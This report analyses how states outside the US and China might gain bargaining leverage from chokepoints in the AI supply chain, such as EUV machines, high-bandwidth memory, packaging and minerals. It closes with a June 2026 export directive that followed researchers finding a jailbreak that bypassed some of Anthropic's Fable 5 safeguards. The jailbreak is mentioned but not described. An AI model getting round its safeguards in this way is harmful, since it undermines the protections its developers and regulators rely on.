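# How states outside the AI frontier can gain leverage from the foundation model supply chain

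## How foundation models are built and served, and who supplies the inputs

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many other people and firms then adapt to their own uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models, and the most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models. To build one, a developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and a very large body of text, images and code. Serving it to the public requires more of the same chips, running around the clock.

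No country supplies all the inputs on its own. Developers in the United States and China produce nearly all frontier models, so those two count as the leading states. Every other state is a non-leading state, though many writers call the richer or larger ones "middle powers". The leading states buy a good deal from the others. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips, using some machines from the Netherlands, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. Whether a non-leading state can bargain with its part of the supply chain depends first on how large that part is and how many others have a similar one.

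### From quartz to a finished chip

The physical chain begins with minerals. Smelters turn quartz, a common mineral, into silicon metal. Chinese plants produced 87 percent of it in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints by Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York. Chips need far purer silicon, for which China relies on other countries. Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of China's silicon, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, by the Cambridge researcher Siyi Liu (2026).

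Chipmakers also use tiny quantities of other materials that come from even fewer places. China produced about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025 and 79 percent of its tungsten. The systems that power the chips use copper for wiring, rare-earth magnets for wind turbines, and graphite and lithium for grid batteries. Refining tends to be concentrated in fewer countries than mining. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 percent of the world's cobalt, while China refines 79 percent.

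From purified silicon, manufacturers make wafers, the thin discs on which factories build chips. Five firms supply about 90 percent of them.

A factory also needs a chip design, and the best-known designer of AI chips is Nvidia, an American company. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own, as does China's Huawei. Designers use specialised software, and three firms hold 74 percent of the market for it. Estimates of the leading chip designer's share vary. Akimitsu reports an analysts' estimate that a single firm supplies 86 percent of AI chips. In the count behind *What you need to know about AI chips*, a November 2026 overview by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia had about half of unit sales by late 2025 and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Epoch AI's figures are lower, probably because its count includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their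 own data centres, and most of those chips are never sold on the open market.

Most of these designers own no chip factory and send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, primarily in Taiwan. Its factories build each chip in layers by repeatedly printing a pattern onto the wafer with light and etching it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Five firms hold about 70 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment as a whole.

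Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins memory and processor on a single base in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI tracks processor wafers, packaging and memory separately, using a method described in its *AI chip components documentation*, because a count of finished chips cannot show which of the three is limiting production. Memory may have been the limiting component in late 2025.

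Huawei is outside most of this supply chain. American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

The last step is assembly. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware. A typical server has eight accelerators, while the larger systems that fill a rack have 72.

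### From the data centre to the user

The servers go into data centres, which provide power, cooling and network connections. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Electricity is the one input that a builder has to find more or less near the site, and in the United States a typical new power plant waits about five years for its grid connection. Even so, the country hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. This figure is crude because it counts a small server hall the same as a campus that draws a gigawatt.

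Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

To train a model, the developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values, and feeds it text and other material, much of it from the web. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks. The developer then trains the model further on smaller, more expensive datasets, such as answers that people have written or rated. Specialist firms supply much of this data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and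 colleagues, 2026) lists Scale AI and Mercor as examples, and its data link Scale AI to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta as customers. But chips and the time to run them still made up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown in January 2026.

Training produces a file of parameters, and inference means running that file to answer requests. A user's question goes to a data centre, where chips compute a reply piece by piece and send it back. Consumers usually reach a model through its developer's app. Businesses send requests from their own software, often through a cloud provider that hosts the model alongside many others. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameter file, so anyone with suitable chips can run the model themselves.

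At this end the chain looks more like a web. Cen and colleagues collected over 13,000 public documents and extracted some 37,000 links among 4,520 organisations, after cleaning. According to those documents, IBM builds OpenAI's models into its consulting platform, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. Amazon rents out computing power and designs chips, and in 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which develops models. A firm that gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft depends on both companies, and through them on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, though it may have no contract with any of those three.

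### Measuring how concentrated each step is

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Take each supplier's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum, while one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones, so even many minor suppliers hardly change the score. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

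In the last quarter of 2025, for example, SK Hynix held 57 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market, Samsung 22 percent and Micron 21 percent (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Adding the squares of these shares (3,249 + 484 + 441) gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, here about 2.4. The market has three sellers but is more concentrated than that number suggests, because SK Hynix is much larger than the other two.

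Akimitsu put the steps of the chain on this same scale. The results are dated July 2026, though many of the shares they are based on are older.

| Step | Counted by | Largest share | HHI | Date of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model usage | firm | 19% | about 1,150 | 20 July 2026 |
| Cloud infrastructure | firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | late 2025 |
| Chip-design software | firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 2025 |
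| High-bandwidth memory | firm | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | late 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 2025 |
| EUV machines | firm | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | sole maker |
| Cobalt refining | country | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 2024 |
| Rare-earth processing | country | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 2024 |
| Graphite processing | country | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 2024 |
| Gallium production | country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 2025 |

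The index generally rises from the finished product back to the raw inputs. Competition authorities have mostly looked at model developers, but Akimitsu argues that the bottlenecks are further up the supply chain, where merger review is of little use because the suppliers are abroad or controlled by a foreign state. This pattern owes more to where companies and governments have built plants than to geology. China, for example, has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite.

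But copper mining, at the far upstream end, scores 1,206, about the same as model usage, so concentration does not rise steadily upstream. The table also mixes firms with countries, which are hard to compare. TSMC's 90 percent of packaging belongs to one company, while China's 90 percent of rare-earth processing is the combined output of all the companies operating there, and an index by firm could be much lower. For a question about states, the country figure is arguably the right one, provided the government can direct those companies. The scores for packaging and the three refining entries are the leader's share squared, because Akimitsu's convention omits the squares of suppliers that a source does not list individually. These scores are therefore lower bounds, but close ones. If a single rival held the remaining 10 percent of packaging, the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200.

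The entries for high-bandwidth memory and cloud are already out of date. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory down to 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 33 and Micron at 18, which lowers the index to about 3,900. The cloud entry matches the third-quarter shares in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), where Amazon had 29 percent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13. By the second quarter of 2026 their combined share had reached 67 percent, according to newer Synergy data in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Even if the three companies split that share equally, the cloud index would be almost 1,500, so it must have risen, though perhaps not past the 1,800 mark.

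Some of the evidence on chip fabrication is old. Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) comes from a 2021 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the evidence for ASML's monopoly comes partly from the same report. Recent sources broadly support both claims. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview still describes ASML as the only maker of EUV machines and TSMC as the maker of nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and Stanford HAI describes TSMC's position in almost the same terms. Neither gives a newer figure for the share made in Taiwan. TSMC has been investing heavily in factories in Arizona and is also building in Japan and Germany, so 92 percent may now be somewhat high.

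TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's current share of foundry revenue at 72.5 percent, Samsung's at 5.9 percent and the Chinese firm SMIC's at 5.4 percent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration of about 5,320. But they cover all contract chipmaking, including the cheaper chips in televisions and laptops, so they understate TSMC's share of the market for AI chips.

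The model layer is one of the least concentrated parts of the supply chain by company, but it is highly concentrated by country. The largest provider has 19 percent of usage, and no other provider reaches 16 percent. Measured by the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, the concentration index is even lower, at around 490. When frontier releases are grouped by the developer's country instead, the index is 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. A buyer who is unhappy with one developer can switch to many others, but most of them are subject to one of two governments.

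That last figure, above 5,000, is provisional because it rests on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. The full year 2025 is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample that year, and American ones released 68. The squares of those two percentage shares add up to about 4,040, and the other 17 models could add little more than 100 even if they all came from one country. Concentration by country was therefore roughly eight times concentration by developer. The sample is also much wider than the handful of models that lead the field at any moment, and a minor release counts as much as a major one.

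The usage figure is the least reliable. It comes from a single day of activity on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of the activity there in July 2026, and American developers' models drew 33 percent. OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT's own app or whose employer has a contract with a developer, and it probably overrepresents programmers looking for a low price. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Because so much of the revenue goes to two American firms, an index based on revenue would very likely be well above 1,150.

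Public documents contain little information about the other end of the chain. Cen and colleagues started their searches from 36 model developers and read mainly English-language pages, and they report that their coverage is densest around the large developers. A gallium refinery may therefore have few links in such data even if many firms depend on it.

### Where a firm has its headquarters and where it produces

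A country can have a place in the supply chain because its firms do the work, possibly abroad, or because the work happens on its soil, possibly under foreign owners. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) treats the two separately for 47 countries and territories. It divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity. A country holds a headquarters-linked position in an element if a firm headquartered there supplies it, and a territorial position if someone mines, makes or delivers it within the country's borders.

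The two counts can differ widely. Swiss companies account for nine positions, but production and operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activity on its territory. One of those four is outsourced semiconductor assembly and test, in which companies package and check chips for other firms. The Vietnamese government wants to raise the country's share of world assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years.

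What a government can do depends partly on whether it hosts a company's headquarters or its factories. Switzerland can regulate a company headquartered there, but the company's factories may be subject to another state's law. Vietnam can tax a foreign-owned plant, inspect it or refuse it a permit, but the foreign owner controls the designs and the customers and decides whether to stay. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link by itself amounts to government control. The share of a company's production located outside its home state can also change over time. Each advanced factory that TSMC opens in Arizona adds to the chipmaking capacity on US territory, while the company's headquarters remains in Taiwan.

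The United States and China hold multiple positions in most or all of the 14 layers. Most European countries hold several positions in a smaller number of layers, while Japan takes part in many layers but holds fewer positions in each. Many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe appear in only one or two layers. These counts measure breadth, and a country's total does not show how strong its positions are. The Dutch position in EUV machines, which no other country shares, counts the same as a position that twenty countries hold.

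Governments do not always seem to know which elements of the supply chain they could draw on. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that roughly a third of all references to specific elements concerned four of them: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. The documents never mentioned a third of the 137 elements.

### How the world's compute divides

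The two leading states, the United States and China, differ more in compute than in any other input. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. The estimate used customs records and included the chips that China makes for itself.

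The American figure fits what other sources show, but China's is much less certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the top of the smuggling range would be about 9 percent of the world's compute, nearly as much as the whole share that Epoch AI assigns to China. It is hard to know how much of this smuggled compute a count from customs records already includes.

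An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15 percent. The later estimate of 10 percent for China does not show that its share fell, because the two were made differently. The earlier one came from a list of known clusters that covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) acknowledges, and the later one follows chips across borders.

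China is a leading state because of its models, despite lagging in chips. Chinese organisations released more of the 2025 models in Akimitsu's sample than American organisations did. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. No other country comes close to the United States or China. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles in the 2025 list of AI clusters.

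American companies almost certainly own part of the remaining 18 percent too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The 72 percent located in the United States also has to include the chips of SpaceX and every other American owner, so some of the five companies' chips must be in other countries. Non-leading states therefore own only part of the 18 percent they host, though how much is unclear.

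## When a dependency gives a state leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the concentration index as a measure of political power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using it to show how much a country's trade depended on a few partners. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) points out that economists have since used it mostly to study competition between firms. A high score shows that a few suppliers share a market, but not that one supplier's government can change another government's decision.

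A country depends on an input if it would be worse off without it. Nearly every country depends on copper, but so many countries mine it that no single seller can do much harm by refusing to sell. Concentration is how few sellers a market currently has. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that buyers could not readily replace or go around if the supply stopped. Leverage is the ability to change another state's decision because that state would lose something it needs by refusing.

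A market can be concentrated without being a chokepoint. China refines most of the world's cobalt, but carmakers can use batteries that contain none. According to Akimitsu, one such type grew from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Akimitsu nevertheless argues that a high index at any of these steps reflects a real bottleneck, because each step is narrow enough that users have no substitute. This argument is convincing for EUV lithography machines but much less so for cobalt. A state that controls a chokepoint may still have no leverage if cutting off the supply would do it more harm than it could bear.

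### Unequal trade and network hubs

Hirschman's own theory was about unequal trade. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up 2 percent of the neighbour's imports. Stopping the trade would cause a crisis in the small country but only inconvenience the neighbour. A large state can therefore steer trade towards small partners and later exploit their dependence. Hirschman was thinking of the pressure Germany put on its neighbours before the Second World War.

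Large states depend on smaller ones for some parts of the chip supply chain. The American economy is many times larger than the Dutch one, yet American chip designers cannot get their best chips made without Dutch machines.

Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Firms tend to route their business through a few hubs because it is cheaper and everyone else already uses them. A government with authority over a hub can use it against other states. Farrell and Newman call this weaponised interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

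One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A government with authority over such a hub can read the traffic to learn what its adversaries are doing. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. The government can also shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. An export licensing office gives a government a little of both powers, because officials learn from applications who is buying what and can stop a sale by refusing a license.

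A state with a hub on its territory also needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The United States could make internet companies hand over information, but in 2019 it had no institution that could make them cut off another country. Farrell and Newman concluded that only the United States and a few others, chiefly the European Union and increasingly China, benefited from weaponised interdependence. Other states might still be able to disrupt a network, but that is a much weaker position.

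Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose theory Farrell and Newman were arguing against, expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. The near-monopolies in lithography and advanced packaging fit Farrell and Newman's theory better. But Keohane and Nye also stressed that dependence is usually mutual, and it often is in the chip supply chain.

### The power to set the rules

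A state may also get its way without threatening anyone. The British scholar Susan Strange defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She thought it came from control over security, production, credit and knowledge.

The US Foreign Direct Product Rule, for example, lets American officials control exports of goods that foreign firms make with American technology or software. A company in Europe or Japan may therefore need an American licence to sell its own product to a third country. *Challenges to Chokepoints* argues that this power leaves the Netherlands with little leverage over Washington, even though the only maker of EUV machines is Dutch.

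*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) goes further and calls compute a fifth source of structural power, on which Strange's other four increasingly depend. But two of the three mechanisms Ereli describes, export controls and deals that bundle chips with security guarantees, are ordinary threats and offers. Guzzini (1993) had already objected to stretching the concept of power in this way, and proposed keeping "power" for what particular agents do and using "governance" for effects that no particular agent brings about. Leverage is power in this narrow sense, because one government has to want something and another has to give way. Structural power still matters to leverage, mainly because it determines how severely the other side can retaliate.

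### Joining threats together

Suppose country A supplies an input that country B needs. IMF economists (2026) explain that B will comply with A's demand if losing the input would be worse than complying. A's threat is stronger if A also controls other things that B needs, such as foreign capital, because it can then inflict a larger loss.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formally models this leverage. In each period, a firm orders inputs from foreign suppliers, who deliver before the firm pays. No court can fully enforce the contract, so the firm could keep the goods without paying. The suppliers can respond only by refusing all its future orders. The firm therefore pays as long as the future value of the relationship exceeds the one-off gain from not paying.

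Now a powerful state, which the model calls a hegemon, coordinates the suppliers so that a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. The firm has more to lose, so suppliers can trust it with larger orders, and it earns more. The hegemon can then ask for something in return, such as dropping a rival's technology. The firm agrees as long as

value of accepting ≥ value of rejecting

Economists call this a participation constraint. The gap between the two sides is the most the hegemon can demand. It can widen the gap by making acceptance more attractive or threatening to make rejection more painful. Foreign banks obey American sanctions on third countries, even where the banned business is legal at home, because their dealings with the United States are worth more to them.

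A demand on one firm can also change what others do. For example, the United States pressed European firms and governments to stop using Huawei's telecommunications equipment. In the model, such equipment becomes more useful as more buyers adopt it, so if European buyers drop it, adoption also falls in countries that Washington cannot pressure directly.

Joint threats favour the United States and China, which hold positions in most or all layers of the AI supply chain, over a state with one strong position. But the main version of the model partly assumes this result, because it assumes that a single country can coordinate threats. We cannot use it to judge whether several smaller states could do the same together. Clayton and colleagues also say the field still needs credible causal evidence on what economic threats achieve.

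### Higher prices and lost supply

A supplier can hurt buyers by raising its price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows that for the minerals in AI hardware, only the refusal is much of a threat. Let C be the cost of making one chip, p the price of an input, and x the amount of that input in each chip. The input's share of the cost is

θ = p × x / C

and the sensitivity of the chip's cost to the input's price equals that share:

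∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

A 1 percent rise in the input's price thus raises the chip's cost by θ times 1 percent.

A hypothetical chip costs $3,000 to make and contains $3 worth of some metal, so θ is 0.001, or 0.1 percent. If the metal's price doubles, the chip costs $3,003, which is 0.1 percent more. If the price rises tenfold, the chip costs $3,027, or 0.9 percent more. The formula is exact only for small changes, but it also works for large ones if the factory keeps using the same amount of metal. If nobody will sell the metal at any price, the factory cannot make the chip.

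Electricity is a partial exception. It is the largest cost of operating a model, excluding hardware, so its price noticeably affects operating costs, but it is a small part of the total cost with hardware included.

How much a buyer loses when the supply stops depends on how easily it can use something else. Clayton and colleagues give a formula for a whole economy. If a foreign state cuts off goods that take a share Ω of the country's spending, the loss is

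loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing ones, and β describes returns to scale. The formula applies when σ is above 1. The table converts the loss into a percentage fall in output, using an invented β of 0.9.

| Share of spending cut off | Easy to replace (σ = 5) | Hard to replace (σ = 1.5) | Almost impossible to replace (σ = 1.01) |
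|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 17% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 9% |

When σ is 1 or lower, losing any input stops production. An input that accounts for a thousandth of spending therefore gives a supplier leverage only if buyers have almost nothing to replace it with.

A small cost share also helps the supplier, which loses very little revenue by withholding the input. A state that blocks its largest technology exporter gives up far more. But buyers can afford to stockpile a cheap input, and a government that expects trouble probably will.

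### Three conditions and a bargaining example

Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about lithography exports, and set out three conditions that a non-leading state has to meet:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading state cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading state more than it would cost the supplier.
3. The supplier can withstand escalation by the leading state, at least for a relevant period.

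The first condition covers potential alternatives as well as existing rivals, because a chokepoint is weaker if a new supplier could enter the market or buyers could invent a way around it.

The escalation in the third condition can be vertical or horizontal. In vertical escalation, the leading state retaliates in the same supply chain, for instance by withholding components that the supplier needs. In horizontal escalation, it retaliates in another field, such as trade, finance or defence. During the Suez crisis of 1956, for example, the United States threatened to withdraw support for the pound, and its ally Britain pulled its troops back from the canal.

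A simple inequality captures most of this. Let L be what the leading state loses if the supply stops, S what the supplier loses in sales, and R what retaliation costs the supplier. Assume for now that the issue in dispute is worth the same amount, X, to both sides. The supplier will carry out its threat only if the issue is worth more than S + R. The leading state will give in only if holding out would cost it more than X. The threat therefore works when

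S + R < X < L

Here is an example with invented numbers. A small country makes a machine that the leading state needs, and it wants the leading state to drop a trade rule. The issue is worth $10 billion to each side. Withholding the machine would cost the leading state $40 billion and the small country $6 billion. If the leading state can't retaliate, the threat is believable because carrying it out would cost the small country less than the issue is worth, and the leading state should give in because losing the machine would cost it more than the issue is worth.

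Now suppose the leading state signals that it would respond with tariffs and a ban on components, which would cost the small country $15 billion. Carrying out the threat would then cost the small country $21 billion, for a gain of $10 billion. The leading state knows the small country would not go through with it, so it refuses. The leading state depends on the machine as much as before, since it would still lose $40 billion without it, but the threat is no longer credible.

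The small country still has some leverage on very important issues. If the dispute were worth $30 billion to each side, the inequality would hold again, because 21 < 30 < 40. This suggests that a chokepoint is more useful for protecting vital interests than for pursuing moderate policy aims.

A threat may also work if the leading state is unsure whether the supplier would carry it out. If giving in would cost the leading state $10 billion and a cutoff would cost it $40 billion, it should give in once it puts the chance of a cutoff above 25 percent. It might put the chance that high if the supplier has an unpredictable government or an angry public, even though carrying out the threat would be irrational for the supplier.

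I would treat Dylan's second condition as a rule of thumb, because it holds strictly only when both sides care about the issue equally. Suppose the issue is worth $30 billion to the supplier and $5 billion to the leading state. The supplier could then sensibly accept a $20 billion loss to inflict a $10 billion loss on the leading state, which would do better to concede.

Retaliation usually harms the leading state too, so the supplier may doubt that the state would retaliate. But a leading state threatens many countries over many years. Clayton and colleagues note that this can give it a reason to carry out a threat against one country even when doing so harms itself, because the others are watching. A state with one chokepoint has fewer chances to build a reputation for carrying out its threats.

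### How soon the loss is felt

The losses in the inequality arrive at different times. If a supplier withholds new lithography machines, the existing ones keep running, and the damage comes later, when planned factories open late or make fewer chips. Withholding servicing probably has an effect within weeks or months, as machines break down or drift out of adjustment. Dylan notes that ASML's engineers work alongside its machines, and that some repairs depend on skills they can learn only from experience. Withholding memory would likely also take weeks or months to have an effect, depending on how many finished stacks the buyer has in stock.

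Access to a model that runs on someone else's servers can end within a day. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that users in allied countries had no warning when an American export directive led a developer to disable two models worldwide in June 2026.

The "relevant period" in Dylan's third condition matters so much because a slow threat gives the leading state time to stockpile, find another supplier or retaliate first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that retaliation costs the supplier $1 billion a month from the start, while the withheld machines cost the leading state nothing for a year and $4 billion a month after that. The supplier would lose $12 billion before the leading state lost anything. Over five years the leading state would lose far more than the supplier, but few governments could hold out that long.

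Speed has a drawback, though. A sudden cutoff leaves little time to negotiate and invites an equally sudden response.

### Refusing a demand and obtaining something

Farrell and Newman mention that a state can use a hub to compel another state to change its policy or to deter it from acting. Deterrence is usually easier for a non-leading state.

Suppose a leading state demands that a supplier stop selling to a rival. The supplier can refuse by continuing to sell, which leaves the leading state to take the first step that hurts its own interests. The leading state has reason to hesitate, because the supplier could withhold its product in return. If the supplier instead wants something new, such as guaranteed access to frontier models or a say in how developers test them, it has to take that first step itself and risk retaliation.

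The stakes often differ as well. An outside demand may affect the supplier's own laws or export earnings, which the supplier probably cares about more than the leading state does. So a supplier's success in delaying or softening a demand is only weak evidence that it could have obtained a concession on another subject. Many negotiations fall between these two cases, with the supplier expecting to comply eventually and bargaining over the timing or the compensation.

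### The government and the firm

A private company holds the chokepoint that people may attribute to "the Netherlands" or "South Korea". The company wants to sell its product and would bear most of the lost sales, S, if its government blocked exports. It may get nothing from the concession, X, that the government wants. The company can also use its position to charge more or choose which customers to serve first, without giving its government any influence in foreign policy.

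To turn the company's position into leverage, the government needs a law that lets it override the company's interests, such as an export licensing law. It also needs people who understand the product. The company holds much of that knowledge and has a reason to present the facts in its own favour.

A leading state can also bypass a foreign government and press its firms directly. Clayton and colleagues note that leading states often do this, in many cases against the wishes of the firms' own governments. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, but the United States regularly pressures it to join in financial sanctions. The United States has had much of the benefit of SWIFT, one of the most important hubs in world finance, even though Belgium hosts it.

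### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Much of the writing on AI supply chains focuses on compute. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is unusually governable because of four properties, which Akimitsu lists: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced through a very concentrated supply chain. Each property has weaknesses that matter to a state looking for leverage.

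Compute is much easier to detect than an algorithm or a copied dataset because chips are physical objects, and large data centres take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. Outsiders can often spot a single large site, but they find it much harder to count all compute. The high estimate of chip smuggling into China is more than five times the low one, and Epoch AI's 2025 list of AI clusters missed most of the world's compute.

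Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published idea. Refusing works best before the sale, since the seller usually cannot recall chips once the buyer has them. A developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent chips located in another country over the internet. A user who can do neither may still download an open-weight model that someone else has trained, although running it also takes some compute.

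Officials can also count chips and add up their processing power, so they can write a compute limit into a rule. But the amount of compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. China releases about as many models as the United States while using a small fraction of the compute. Better training methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit becomes less meaningful over time.

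Non-leading states are most interested in the concentrated supply chain, but they share control of it with one another and with the United States. Farrell and Newman point out that when several states hold the hubs, they may have to coordinate to use them. Each new restriction also gives China another reason to expand Huawei's separate manufacturing chain.

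## Dependence on foreign models and cloud services

Non-leading states supply parts of the chain, but they also depend on the models it produces. If a non-leading state used its chokepoint as leverage, a leading state could retaliate by withholding those models.

A business usually uses a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending requests from one program to another. The business doesn't receive the model's parameter file, so if the developer stops serving its requests, it has no copy of the model to run.

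Renting a model through a cloud company does not protect a customer from an order to the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, cloud customers lost them at the same time as everyone else because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier. European customers have few alternatives at home. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official figures that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing. The EU's best-known model developer, France's Mistral, lags behind its American competitors.

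### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States first tried to control models through their parameter files. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to advanced chips, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none, and all other countries faced national caps on computing power. The law firm Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) describes the caps as unprecedented. Europe was split between the top two tiers, with much of the east in the second.

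The framework also required a licence to send the parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models to many countries. This requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to reach the threshold.

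This rule would hardly have affected a foreign customer with an API account, because the parameters never leave the developer's servers. The Trump administration rescinded the framework on 13 May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The underlying export control law stayed in force.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws in software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards.

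Officials considered this dangerous. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, which is that the technique revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested several older models, including a Chinese open-weight one, and reported that they found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some of the officials involved reportedly also came to see the document that prompted the alarm as misleading.

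The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for access to either model by any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

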